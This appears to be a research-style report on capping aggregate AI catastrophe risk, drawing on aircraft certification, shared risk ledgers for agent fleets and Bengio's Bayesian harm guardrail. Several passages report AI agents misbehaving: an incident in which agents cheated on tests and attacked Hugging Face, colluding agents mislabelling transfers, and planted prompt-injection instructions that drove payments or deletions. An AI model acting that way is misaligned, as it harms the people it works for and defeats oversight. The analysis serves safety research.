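One incident at one company does not support precise conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts. They could not run experiments on the main model involved. OpenAI set the period they examined and could remove confidential information from the report, although they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in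 other circumstances. Because the agents were mostly copies of one model, the incident provides little evidence about whether models from competing companies would cooperate in this way.

### Measuring dangerous failures

The studies of test errors are good evidence against assuming that AI models fail independently. But they do not measure how often several models would cause, or fail to prevent, a catastrophe at the same time. They mostly concern frequent mistakes, and the same correlation matters much more for rare ones. If two models each fail with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is c, the chance that both fail is

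p² + c × p × (1 − p).

| Chance that each model fails | Both fail if independent | Both fail if the correlation is 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 11.1% | 1.2 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 11 times |
| 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 1,000 times |

A correlation of 0.1 between two models' failures would hardly matter on a difficult test where each model gets 30% of the questions wrong. For a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same correlation would make a joint failure about 1,000 times as likely as if the models failed independently. Nobody knows the correlation for catastrophic failures. It could be lower than for test errors if companies' safeguards are very different, or higher if one new attack technique works on all of them. Whether a high correlation would be good or bad depends on how many systems have to fail to cause a catastrophe.

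For one model that checks another, Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of undetected flaws by the rate that independence would predict:

(flaws that get past the checker) ÷ (how often the first model makes flaws × how often the checker misses flaws from other sources).

Suppose a model writes dangerous code in 10% of tasks, and its checker misses 5% of the dangerous code that researchers have planted. If the two models' errors were independent, 0.5% of tasks would end with undetected dangerous code. If the actual figure is 2%, the ratio of actual to expected is 4, so the checker is four times as likely to miss this model's flaws as planted ones. Researchers need to measure the ratio again whenever either model changes, and separately for different kinds of flaw. Ghanem's article is theoretical and contains no original measurements.

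A similar study of several developers' systems would start by defining a dangerous failure, such as sabotaging a task or attacking a system outside the task. Researchers would then put every system through the same simulated situations many times, with its normal safeguards in place. The most useful result would be how often one, two, three or more systems fail in the same situation, compared with how often that would happen if their failures were independent. An average correlation between pairs would not be enough, because it doesn't show how often many systems fail at once.

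The test situations should include some that are likely to trigger failures in many systems, such as impossible tasks, misleading instructions and newly discovered attacks. Repeating each situation would help distinguish systems that fail in it reliably from those that fail only occasionally. Researchers should also compare agents that can communicate with agents that cannot, since it is unclear from OpenAI's incident how much of the joint behaviour depended on communication.

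Even a large study could not directly observe the rarest failures. To show with 95% confidence that two systems fail together in fewer than 1 in 100,000 situations, researchers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a joint failure, in simulations that resemble real use. They would probably have to study milder, more frequent failures, then argue that serious ones tend to occur together in the same way. For example, they could study attempts to cheat on tests, since the attack on Hugging Face grew out of such attempts.

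## Aircraft certification: one accident target divided among many failures

Most nuclear regulators set a risk limit for one reactor and let the total depend on the number of reactors. Aviation regulators started with a total for a whole aircraft and divided it among possible failures. Their limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is one failure's share of that total.

### Where one in a billion comes from

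British regulators developed the approach in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance on section 25.1309 of its rules for large aircraft, gives the history. The British estimated that serious accidents happened about once per million flight-hours, and that the aircraft's own systems, such as its flight controls, caused about a tenth of them. They wanted a new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed all its systems together to cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight-hours.

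This total was hard to use. Nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed every system numerically and added up the results. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour.

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, whatever combination of failures produces it. It is catastrophic if it would kill multiple people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European regulator EASA, gives the same derivation and states that the number one hundred was an arbitrary assumption.

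Less severe failure conditions have looser limits. A "hazardous" one, which might kill a few people on board, may occur no more than about once in ten million flight-hours, and a "major" one, which significantly reduces safety margins, no more than about once in 100,000.

The rules also prohibit any single failure from causing a catastrophic failure condition, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

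### Why these shares add up

By the union bound, if each of a hundred failure conditions has a probability of at most one in a billion, the probability that at least one occurs is at most one in ten million, even if the failures are not independent. The individual limits keep the total within the target because regulators derived them from that target. If regulators had picked one in a hundred million because it sounded safe, a hundred failure conditions could have caused as many serious accidents as all causes combined did before.

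Dependence between failures still matters within each share. Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if two separate channels fail in the same hour, and each channel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in ten billion hours, which is a tenth of the limit. But if just 1% of each channel's failures come from a common cause that disables both, they fail together about once in ten million hours. That rate is a hundred times the limit and equals the budget for all the aircraft's systems together.

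The FAA warns that failures that engineers assume are independent may not be independent in practice. It asks manufacturers to look for local faults that could damage several pieces of equipment, outside events such as fires and bird strikes, and design or maintenance errors that affect several parts at once.

The total also depends on the number of failure conditions. An aircraft with 200 of them could comply with every individual limit and still have twice the intended total. A manufacturer might also describe one failure condition as three to triple its allowance. Defining failure conditions by their effects makes this harder but does not prevent it.

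### More flying, more accidents

The target is a rate per hour, so it allows more accidents each year as people fly more. Boeing counted 56.5 million flight-hours and 25.6 million departures by Western-built commercial jets in 2014, the Flight Safety Foundation reported, or about 2.2 hours per flight. The International Air Transport Association, IATA (2026), counted 38.7 million flights in 2025. If the average flight is still as long, airlines now fly about 85 million hours a year. (This may be a little high, because IATA includes propeller aircraft, which tend to make shorter flights.)

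Under a limit of one serious accident per ten million flight-hours, aircraft systems could have caused about 5.7 such accidents in 2014 and 8.5 in 2025. To keep the yearly number the same, regulators would have had to lower the limit by about a third.

Actual results are much better than the target allows. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) lists one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025, from all causes, not just aircraft systems. The FAA says that its probabilities are not accident-rate goals, and it attributes the good safety record to fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well as to numerical limits such as one in a billion.

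Engineers normally calculate the probability of a failure during a typical flight and divide it by the flight's length in hours. A failure that is dangerous only during landing therefore looks half as likely on an aircraft whose flights are twice as long, although each landing is just as risky.

### Failures outside the sum

The sum covers only some failures. The FAA handles jammed flight controls, bursting engine rotors and faulty evacuation equipment under other rules. It says the probability of an evacuation equipment failure cannot be determined, because too many things can lead to an evacuation. Design and software errors are also hard to include in the sum because, unlike failures of worn parts, they do not occur at a steady rate. EASA relies partly on checks of the development process to find them. Most dangerous AI behaviour would probably be more like a design error than the failure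 of a worn part.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer puts a failure in the wrong category. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a false reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classified this kind of malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The ban on catastrophic single failures therefore did not apply, and the permitted probability of the malfunction was at least a hundred times higher than for a catastrophic one.

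If Boeing had classified the malfunction as catastrophic, the limit would have been one occurrence per billion flight-hours. All the world's airlines together take about twelve years to fly that many hours. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes with fewer than 400 aircraft in service.

The US Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA now emphasises in its guidance that manufacturers should clearly document failure modes and pilots' response times. Manufacturers may count on pilots to correct a failure only if doing so does not take exceptional skill or strength. The limit is still one in a billion.

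### Dividing 0.1% among AI developers

Suppose society accepts a 0.1% annual risk of an AI catastrophe. There are ten developers with five models each, and each model could cause a catastrophe in four ways: by helping someone make biological weapons, by helping with cyberattacks, by sabotaging infrastructure on its own, or by escaping human control. An equal division gives each model and pathway

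0.1% ÷ (10 × 5 × 4) = 0.0005%, or 5 in a million a year.

Each developer's total is 0.01% a year, or 100 in a million. When ten developers each had a cap of 0.1%, their combined risk could reach 1%. Here it cannot exceed 0.1% if the estimates are right and the list of pathways is complete. A complete list would include catastrophes that arise only from interactions between systems. If the regulator set aside a fifth of the budget for these, each of the 200 shares would fall to 4 in a million.

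Giving the budget to developers is better than giving it to models, because a developer that releases a sixth model then has to fit that model's risk within its own 100 in a million, and the total stays the same. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar division within one AI system, whose risk budget is the sum of separate limits for its datasets, hardware and models.

Adding up fixed shares may overstate the risk, because people can react to warnings. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes this objection to treating several AI systems as independent risks. It describes a policy under which a developer withdraws all its AI systems after a clear attempt to cause a catastrophe, and redeploys them only after a new safety review. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, a 60% chance of being caught and a 30% chance of failing unnoticed. If nobody reacts, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing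 at least one catastrophe. If the developer withdraws its systems as soon as it catches an attempt, the chance that one succeeds first is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6) = 14%,

however many attempts the systems would otherwise have made. For the whole industry to benefit in the same way, every developer would have to react when any one of them caught an attempt.

### Testing a share of 5 in a million

A developer could try to show that it is within its share by testing a model many times without a failure. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Confirming a share of 5 in a million with 95% confidence therefore takes

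3 ÷ 0.000005 = 600,000 trials without a single failure.

Confirming all 200 shares separately would take 120 million trials. Because each share is an annual probability, each trial would have to represent a whole year of the model's use. If developers tested single conversations instead, and a model had a billion conversations a year, they would need about 600 trillion trials per share.

A regulator with access to every developer's results could confirm the total with much less testing. It would need 3,000 simulated years for each of the 200 shares, or 600,000 in all. If no failures occurred, the regulator could be 95% confident that the combined risk was below 0.1%. But it would not know whether each developer had kept to its own share. A single failure anywhere would also leave the total unconfirmed.

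Confirming a limit of one failure per billion flight hours by flying would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 35 years of the world's air traffic. Aircraft manufacturers instead measure how often individual parts fail, then calculate how often dangerous combinations of failures occur. AI developers can't yet do this, because a language model has no parts with known failure rates, and separate AI safeguards may well fail together.

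### Ways to divide the budget

A single manufacturer holds all the shares of an aircraft's accident target, so nobody else loses if one failure condition gets a larger share than another, but AI developers would be competing with each other for shares of a global risk cap.

Equal shares are the simplest to administer. But a small company that serves a few hospitals would get as large a share as one with a billion users, and a company might split in two to claim a second share. Shares based on size would avoid these problems, but they would favour companies that are already large and encourage others to expand before the regulator measured them.

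The regulator could also give a larger share of the risk budget to developers whose models do more good. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests that a developer should consider expected benefits when it divides its own budget among capabilities. Comparing benefits across companies is harder. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators derived an acceptable ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, using company revenues to estimate aviation's benefits. They point out that revenue may miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

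Auctioning the shares would avoid the need to judge benefits, but it would favour companies with more money. Developers could then trade their shares. Suppose developers A and B each hold a share of 100 in a million. A can reduce its risk to 40 for $10 million, while B's risk is 160 and reducing it to 100 would cost $50 million. If A makes the reduction and sells the 60 it no longer needs to B for $30 million, each is $20 million better off than if B had paid for its own reduction. Their combined risk is still 200 in a million.

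The trade works only if the estimates are right. If A's true risk is 400 in a million instead of 40, A had no spare allowance to sell, and the two developers together have a risk of 560 in a million, almost three times their combined allowance. Nobody can measure a probability of catastrophe the way an inspector measures a factory's emissions, so an underestimate may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

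Even without trade, a low estimate lets a developer release more models within the same share. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify companies' estimates or require outside assessors. They also suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking different assessors about each. For biological weapons, for example, one assessor could estimate how much a model helps with getting the idea, and another how much it helps with acquiring the material. This makes it harder for any one assessor to steer the result, but a developer that wanted a low total could still choose assessors who tend to give low answers.

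### Joining and refusing

If an eleventh developer joined, the regulator could reduce everyone's share from 100 to 91 in a million. Existing developers would object, since some might have to withdraw a model because a competitor had arrived. The regulator could postpone this problem by holding back a fifth of the budget at the start. Each of the original ten would then start with 80 in a million, and two more developers could join on the same terms. After that, a newcomer would have to buy a share from another developer or wait for one to become available.

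A developer that refused to take part would be a bigger problem. If it had a 0.1% annual risk, it would use the whole budget, and the other nine would have to eliminate their risk to stay within the cap. Whoever is responsible for the total therefore needs the power to stop a developer from operating, perhaps through licences or control over computing hardware.

This points to governments as the ones to set risk limits for AI. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. There, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that their products are safe enough. AI companies still mainly govern themselves. Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk limits.

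But a national regulator could control only the developers in its own country, so governments would first have to divide the global cap among themselves. Aviation offers little precedent for this. US and European authorities harmonised their safety assessment rules in the 1980s, but they were agreeing on a rate per flight-hour, which did not require either side to accept less flying so that the other could have more.

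### What people have proposed for AI

No published proposal appears to divide one probability of catastrophe among AI developers. Developers also have not stated shares that could be added up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored almost all providers below 10% on how well they define their risk tolerance, and xAI set no risk tolerance for loss of control.

Anterola and colleagues propose translating companies' different thresholds into common minimum standards that outsiders could audit. This would make developers easier to compare, but the standards alone would not set a limit on total risk. A regulator would need both that limit and something like these standards before it could assign each developer a share.

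Some proposals divide a fixed total, but they measure it in computing power. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of computing hardware and robots, and governments auction tradable permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests a yearly limit on the computation companies use to run AI for consumers, mainly to encourage efficiency. It exempts training because a limit there might harm research. It also contrasts cap-and-trade with credit schemes, which reward companies for doing better than a baseline but let total emissions rise as the economy grows.

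The same chips can run a harmless model or a dangerous one, so a cap on computing power has the opposite weakness to aviation's limit, which controls the risk per hour but not the number of hours. Combining a cap on computing power with a limit on risk per unit of computing would give a ceiling on the total:

total risk ≤ units of computing power × highest permitted risk per unit.

The regulator would not need to know how many developers there were, as long as it could count the chips. It would still need to estimate the risk per unit and update that estimate as developers learned to build more capable models with the same hardware.

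## A fleet of AI agents with one shared risk ledger

If every party gets a fixed share of a risk budget, one can run out while another has plenty left. A shared ledger avoids this by keeping one running account of the risk already committed, which every party must check before adding more. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) tests such a ledger on a simulated company whose AI agents buy from suppliers. None of these purchases could cause a catastrophe, but the company has the same problem as a regulator with many AI developers: the total risk can be too high even when every agent keeps to its own limit.

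### Fifty purchasing agents

The company has fifty agents, each buying for one product line. An agent may spend up to $50,000 on an order, and a rate limit stops it from ordering too often. The company will accept at most $250,000 a day in unrecoverable losses. It can usually get part of the money back, for instance by cancelling. It recovers 75% on average, so it expects to lose $5,000 on a $20,000 order.

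The simulated day has 1,000 time steps, or ticks. In a normal tick, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. Then a price alert reaches all the agents, and the chance rises to 5% for 50 ticks. These settings imply about 24 orders in the calm part of the day and 125 during the alert. Each agent has a good reason to buy, and none breaks a rule.

The limit on each order can't protect the company from this. If each of the fifty agents placed one $50,000 order, they would spend $2.5 million. A quarter of that would be unrecoverable, so the company would lose $625,000, two and a half times what it can accept.

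### How the ledger works

The ledger is part of the software through which the agents act, and the agents can't alter it. When an agent proposes an order, the software takes these steps:

1. It identifies the type of order from the tool and the request, not from the agent's own description. If it can't tell whether an order is refundable, it assumes the more expensive type.
2. It sets a charge for the loss that would survive any recovery. The charge is the 95th percentile of that loss, a level the loss should exceed only one time in twenty. In the simulation this is 52% of the order's value, so a $20,000 order has a charge of $10,400.
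3. It checks the charge against the budgets of the agent, of the workflow the agent belongs to, and of the tenant, here the whole company. It refuses the order if, at any level, charges reserved + charges confirmed + new charge > budget. Otherwise it reserves the charge at all three levels in one indivisible operation.
4. It confirms the charge when the order goes through, or releases it if the agent cancels.

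With a company budget of $250,000, the agents can place orders worth about $481,000 a day, since 52% of that is $250,000.

### Checking and reserving in one step

Suppose the ledger has $10,000 left and two agents each propose an order with a charge of $8,000. If the software checks both orders before it records either, both pass, and the company is $6,000 over budget. This is called double spending. Checking an order and reserving its charge in one atomic (indivisible) operation prevents this, because the second check can't begin until the ledger shows the first reservation.

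Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, produced this error with real AI agents. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each wanted to make a call to a language model that cost 23. When they checked the budget before the call and recorded the cost afterwards, all three went ahead in all 30 trials, spending 69 units each time. When each had to reserve an estimated 31 units first, the budget always held, but only one agent went ahead even though there was room for two calls. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the error happens but not how common it is. Khan's catalogue of budget problems in public bug reports contains 63 confirmed overruns, and 11 of its entries involve this kind of error.

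Telling agents how much of a shared risk budget remains is not enough to keep them within it. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents a joint limit of 20 commands, which the team exceeded in all five runs. When the agents could see the running count, the median fell from 70 commands to 29, but they still exceeded the limit in four runs out of five. They never exceeded it when the software refused the 21st command, or when the two agents that ran commands had fixed quotas of 14 and 6. In an earlier version of the experiment, the software had made no difference because it counted something other than the commands that mattered for the score. Heng used one AI model and only five runs per arrangement, but preventing the agents from passing the limit worked much better than showing them the count.

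Even an atomic reservation can't undo an action that has already happened. Before an action starts, *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, reserves the most that action could use. If the software later can't determine how much the action used, it charges the full amount.

### Results over 300 runs

When only the individual agents' limits applied, every order went through, and the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared ledger, losses stayed within the tolerance in every run and averaged about 0.48 times the tolerance. The average is about 0.48 because the ledger is full when charges reach $250,000, and charges are 52% of an order's value while losses average 25% (0.25 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.48).

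Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then varied the fleet size but kept the tolerance at $250,000. Without a ledger, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with two hundred agents and 48 times with a thousand. The increase comes mostly from the number of orders, since a thousand agents place twenty times as many as fifty. The ledger kept losses near 0.48 times the tolerance at every fleet size, without anyone having to know or control the number of agents.

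A circuit breaker, which stops all orders once losses reach the tolerance, did less well. Losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker detected them instantly, and 2.2 times when it detected them 50 ticks late. The alert lasts only 50 ticks, so by then most of the orders had gone through. Even instant detection would be too late for a catastrophe, because the breaker acts only after losses have occurred.

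The ledger also limited an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into many small ones. The individual limits alone let all of the money through, but the ledger let through only $459,000, however small the transfers, because it deducts from the budget by value, not by number of orders. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000. But an attacker who spread the transfers over three budget periods got 72% of them through, because the budget refilled each period.

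### Work that the ledger refused

The ledger approved all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during it. The alert used up the budget, so even routine orders had to wait until it refilled. An attacker could exploit this to stop the company from working. At a charge of 52%, the $459,000 in transfers would use almost the whole budget. Separate budgets for workflows help. When one workflow misbehaved, another completed 48% of its work under a single company budget, and 89% when the misbehaving workflow was limited to 60% of that budget.

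A larger budget would allow more orders during an alert. But if the company doubled the budget and kept the same tolerance, losses would average 0.96 times the tolerance, and they exceeded it in up to 33% of simulation runs.

The company could instead let a reviewer approve a limited number of extra orders. With up to 50 approvals per period, 93% of the orders after the alert went through, adding $75,000 of exposure. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler record approved exposure separately and exclude it from their measure of overspending. That may suit a company that has chosen to take the extra risk, but a regulator who did the same could report that a global cap had held when total risk was above it.

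### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees that the charges stay within the budget. Whether the losses do depends on the charges, and Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call pricing the central open problem. In some tests they deliberately made the charges wrong:

| Error in the charges | Runs that exceed the tolerance |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Every charge is half what it should be | 32% |
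| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The alert also reduces average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the software raises charges after five ticks | 39% |

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, which is why the two results are so close (32% and 33%). Charges that are too high are easier to notice than charges that are too low, because with low charges everything seems to work until losses occur. When charges were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed value went through, and a company would soon see that its agents could hardly buy anything.

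The reduced recovery can affect many orders at once, for example if every agent has bought the same product and nobody wants to buy it back. An order then loses 75% of its value on average, above its charge of 52%. If this happened to every order in a full ledger, losses would average 0.75 ÷ 0.52, or 1.44 times the tolerance, while the ledger still showed the company within budget.

Raising the charges during the alert works only if the software reacts almost at once. A ten-tick delay was no better than never reacting. During the alert, the agents propose about 2.5 orders per tick at a typical charge of around $8,000, so even an empty ledger fills up in about 13 ticks, after which there is little left to reprice.

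Adding up 95th percentiles can also go wrong when every estimate is correct. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th-percentile loss is zero, so the ledger would let an agent take a hundred such actions without charging for any of them. If they were independent, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 98%. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their measure, value-at-risk, does not add up reliably, and they mention expected shortfall as an alternative. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%, so the charge would be $800,000 per action. Expected shortfalls can be added safely even when losses are related, provided the estimate for each action is right. The problem hardly matters for the simulated orders, which nearly always lose something, but a 95th percentile can leave out a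 rare loss such as a catastrophe.

### Agents that respond to the same instruction

The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents act alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler checked whether real agents do this by examining 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agents read while they work on different tasks. For the 35 planted instructions with at least 20 runs each, an average of 84% of the runs led to the same external effect, such as a payment or a deletion. The lowest share for any of these instructions was 48%.

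This is good evidence that one attack can reach most of a fleet. But the runs were separate tests that the researchers grouped into fleets afterwards, and the planted instructions were written to make agents misbehave. The 59% result also depends on whether losses become harder to recover when many agents act at once, which the recordings don't show. On the other benchmark, agents' effects depended much more on the task than on the agent, which is less surprising because agents with the same task should often do the same thing.

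### Separate budgets for parts of one AI system

The ledger adds up charges for separate actions. *CENTRY*, which divides one AI system's risk budget among its components, measures risk as expected harm. If each component stays within its budget, the guarantee for the whole system is

total risk ≤ dataset budget + hardware budget + model budget + ε,

where ε is the most that interactions between the components can add. Suppose each budget is 3 units of harm, and a dataset about dangerous viruses is fairly harmless in a weak system but not in a powerful one. If the combination can add 20 units, the guarantee allows 29 units, not 9. The paper warns that ε may need a separate estimate in complex systems. It is similar to the extra term that the union bound needs for catastrophes that no single system causes alone.

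The guarantee also holds only with a chosen probability, and only if the estimated chances of exceeding the budgets are reliable. Suppose the chance of any violation over 100 time steps must be at most 5%. If that 5% is split equally among the three components and 100 steps, each component is allowed a 5% ÷ 300, or 0.017%, chance of a violation per step. The union bound then limits the total chance to 5%.

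*CENTRY* would use a system's observed behaviour to estimate how much risk each component contributes, then respond, for example by reducing that component's computing power or requiring human approval. This could catch a gradual increase in risk that a ledger with fixed risk amounts would miss. But because it relies on past behaviour, it might respond too late to a single irreversible action.

### When the total is safe but one part is not

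A cap on the total also has a weakness, because most of the harm may fall on one part. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this in the requests that AI agents send to other software. A payment request, for instance, has separate fields for the account and the amount. An attacker who hides instructions in an email may try to change the account.

Fields that say where something should go, such as an account or a recipient, made up about 12% of all fields in their data. Suppose a company ensures that attackers succeed in changing no more than 1% of all fields. If every change affects a destination, the rate for destinations is

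1% ÷ 0.12 = about 8%.

A cap on the total protects smaller parts less. In one benchmark, a system with a 10% limit let attackers change only 2.9% of fields overall, but it let through every attacked destination.

A company could protect destinations by tightening the overall limit to 0.12%, but the system would then block many harmless requests. Rahman and colleagues instead set a separate limit of 1% for destinations and kept violations at or below 0.3% for all six AI models they tested. This had a high cost too. When the system rejected every suspicious request, agents completed only 9% to 15% of their tasks, compared with about 35% without any defence. (These figures come from recorded runs, so the agents had no chance to try another way.)

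Very rare parts are hard to protect. The researchers' method needs at least 99 examples to confirm a 1% limit, but no model's data had more than 22 fields containing passwords or other credentials. They had to group credentials with other risky fields, so the guarantee applied only to the group as a whole.

A global cap on AI risk could hide the same kind of concentration. If it limited people's average annual risk of death to 1 in a million, people in a country with 12% of the world's population could still face 8 in a million. The purchasing ledger's budgets wouldn't prevent this, because they limit how much risk each agent or workflow creates, not how much falls on any one group. Protecting the country would require a separate budget for the risk to its people.

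### Extending the ledger to rival developers

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's guarantee requires a ledger that identifies who is spending, keeps one consistent balance, counts each reservation once and gets its charges from a trusted source. A company can arrange this for its own agents because it controls the software they use. Competing AI developers have no common system that could refuse an action, and each has a reason to argue for low charges on its own models.

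When a ledger covers several computers, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler distinguish hard budgets, which require coordination before any spending that could break the limit, from advisory budgets, which add up spending afterward and cannot enforce the limit. Developers that only reported their risks to each other would have an advisory budget. Heng's agents exceeded their limit in four out of five runs even though they had an accurate count. Those agents were on the same team, and competing developers would probably show less restraint.

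A hard budget for developers might still be practical if it covered deployments instead of individual actions. A developer could reserve an annual catastrophe risk of 20 in a million before releasing a model and give it back after withdrawing the model. Releases are rare enough that an outside body could take weeks to check each one. But developers might hurry to reserve risk before their competitors did, or hold reservations they didn't need. Limits on each developer's share would reduce this problem but bring back some of the inflexibility of fixed shares. Models with published weights would be harder to budget for, because the developer can't recall the copies. Their reservations might have to stay on the ledger indefinitely, leaving less room each year for new models.

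### Catastrophes without a price

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for harms that have no common price, such as lost data and damage to a company's reputation. A catastrophe could also have its own budget, counted in probability instead of money, so nobody would have to put a dollar value on a million lives. Probabilities are also safer to add than 95th percentiles because, by the union bound, the chance of at least one catastrophe is never more than the sum of the individual chances.

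But a probability ledger would have less margin for error than the one for purchases. The losses on dozens of orders partly average out, which helps keep the total well below the sum of the charges, but small, independent probabilities of catastrophe add up almost in full, as the ten developers' caps did. If every charge were half what it should be, a full ledger would allow almost twice the intended risk.

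Mohammadi and Bindschaedler handle uncertain prices by charging too much rather than too little. For AI, where estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten or more, this could rule out most deployments. The right charge would also be hard to learn from experience. After each order, the purchasing company finds out how much money it recovered and can correct its prices. But an AI developer whose model causes no catastrophe in a year learns almost nothing about whether the charge should have been 10 in a million or 1,000 in a million, because that outcome was at least 99.9% likely in either case.

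## A guardrail that limits the probability of harm from one AI

The accuracy of a shared ledger depends on the risk estimates that go into it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors have proposed a guardrail, a component that estimates the probability that an AI's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. Under certain assumptions, they can prove the estimate will rarely be too low. Their first guarantee, from 2024, applies to each action separately. A 2026 paper sets a limit on the risk one system adds over its whole deployment, which is closer to an individual cap.

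### The most pessimistic plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares judging whether an action is dangerous to consulting a committee. Each member has a theory of how the world works. All the theories fit the evidence equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may outvote the one who is right. It is safer to use the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, because the correct member's prediction cannot exceed it.

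In practice, some theories fit the evidence better than others. The guardrail gives each theory a posterior probability, which combines how believable it was at the start (its prior probability) with how well it predicts the data:

P(theory | data) is proportional to P(theory) × P(data | theory).

The guardrail then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The guardrail estimates an action's risk as the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a limit C.

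Suppose there are four theories:

| Posterior probability of the theory | Probability of harm according to the theory |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 0.5% |
| 8% | 20% |
| 2% | 90% |

If α is 0.1, only the first two theories are plausible, because the third would need a posterior of at least 9.8%. The risk estimate is then 0.5%. If α is 0.05, the third theory is plausible too and the estimate rises to 20%, and if α is 0.01, it rises to 90%. Averaging all four theories, weighted by their posteriors, would give an estimate of 3.6%. With a limit of 1%, a guardrail that used this average would block an action that the guardrail with an α of 0.1 allows. Using the most pessimistic plausible theory is more cautious than averaging only if α is small enough.

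### What the guarantee says

Let τ* be the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the designer will accept. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior probability, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, τ) of any plausible theory τ,

for every action at every point in time. An action that passes the guardrail then has a true probability of harm of at most C.

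This works because misleading evidence can temporarily lower the true theory's probability, but rarely by much. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never falls below a twentieth of the prior. Since α is smaller than that, the theory stays plausible. The result holds even if the environment changes or the AI's own actions affect the data it sees.

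The guarantee mainly assumes that the true theory is on the list. It also requires a suitable α, which depends on the true theory's prior probability, and nobody knows that prior. If it were one in a million and δ were 5%, α would have to be below one in 20 million. A very small α would be safe, but the guardrail could then block actions because of very improbable theories.

### Slot machines that explode

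To test the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that are visible to the agent. A hidden list determines which features pay, and an arm's average payout is the number of paying features it has. Individual payouts vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to each of the 1,024 possible lists and updates these probabilities after each payout.

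If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average payout expected from the best arm, so the arms that pay best are also the most dangerous. Pulling an arm whose average payout equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. The agent can pull up to 25 times per episode and tends to choose arms it expects to pay well. If the guardrail rejects all ten arms, the episode ends early.

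Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four kinds of guardrail at different values of C:

| How the guardrail estimates risk | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|
| It knows the true probability of harm | Almost no deaths at small C, but many at C = 0.1 |
| It averages over all theories | No deaths at small C; frequent deaths at larger C, generally with less reward than the guardrail that knows the truth |
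| It uses the most pessimistic plausible theory, with α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, even at larger C, because it rejects almost everything |
| The same, with α near 1 | Frequent deaths; more reward up to a point, until early deaths start to reduce it at C = 0.1 |
| It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability | About as cautious as the guardrail with α near 0 |

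With intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the one that averages. But a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 20,000, because each list has a prior of 1 in 1,024, and an α above 1 in 1,024 comes with no guarantee. When α is small enough for the 95% guarantee, the agent can hardly do anything.

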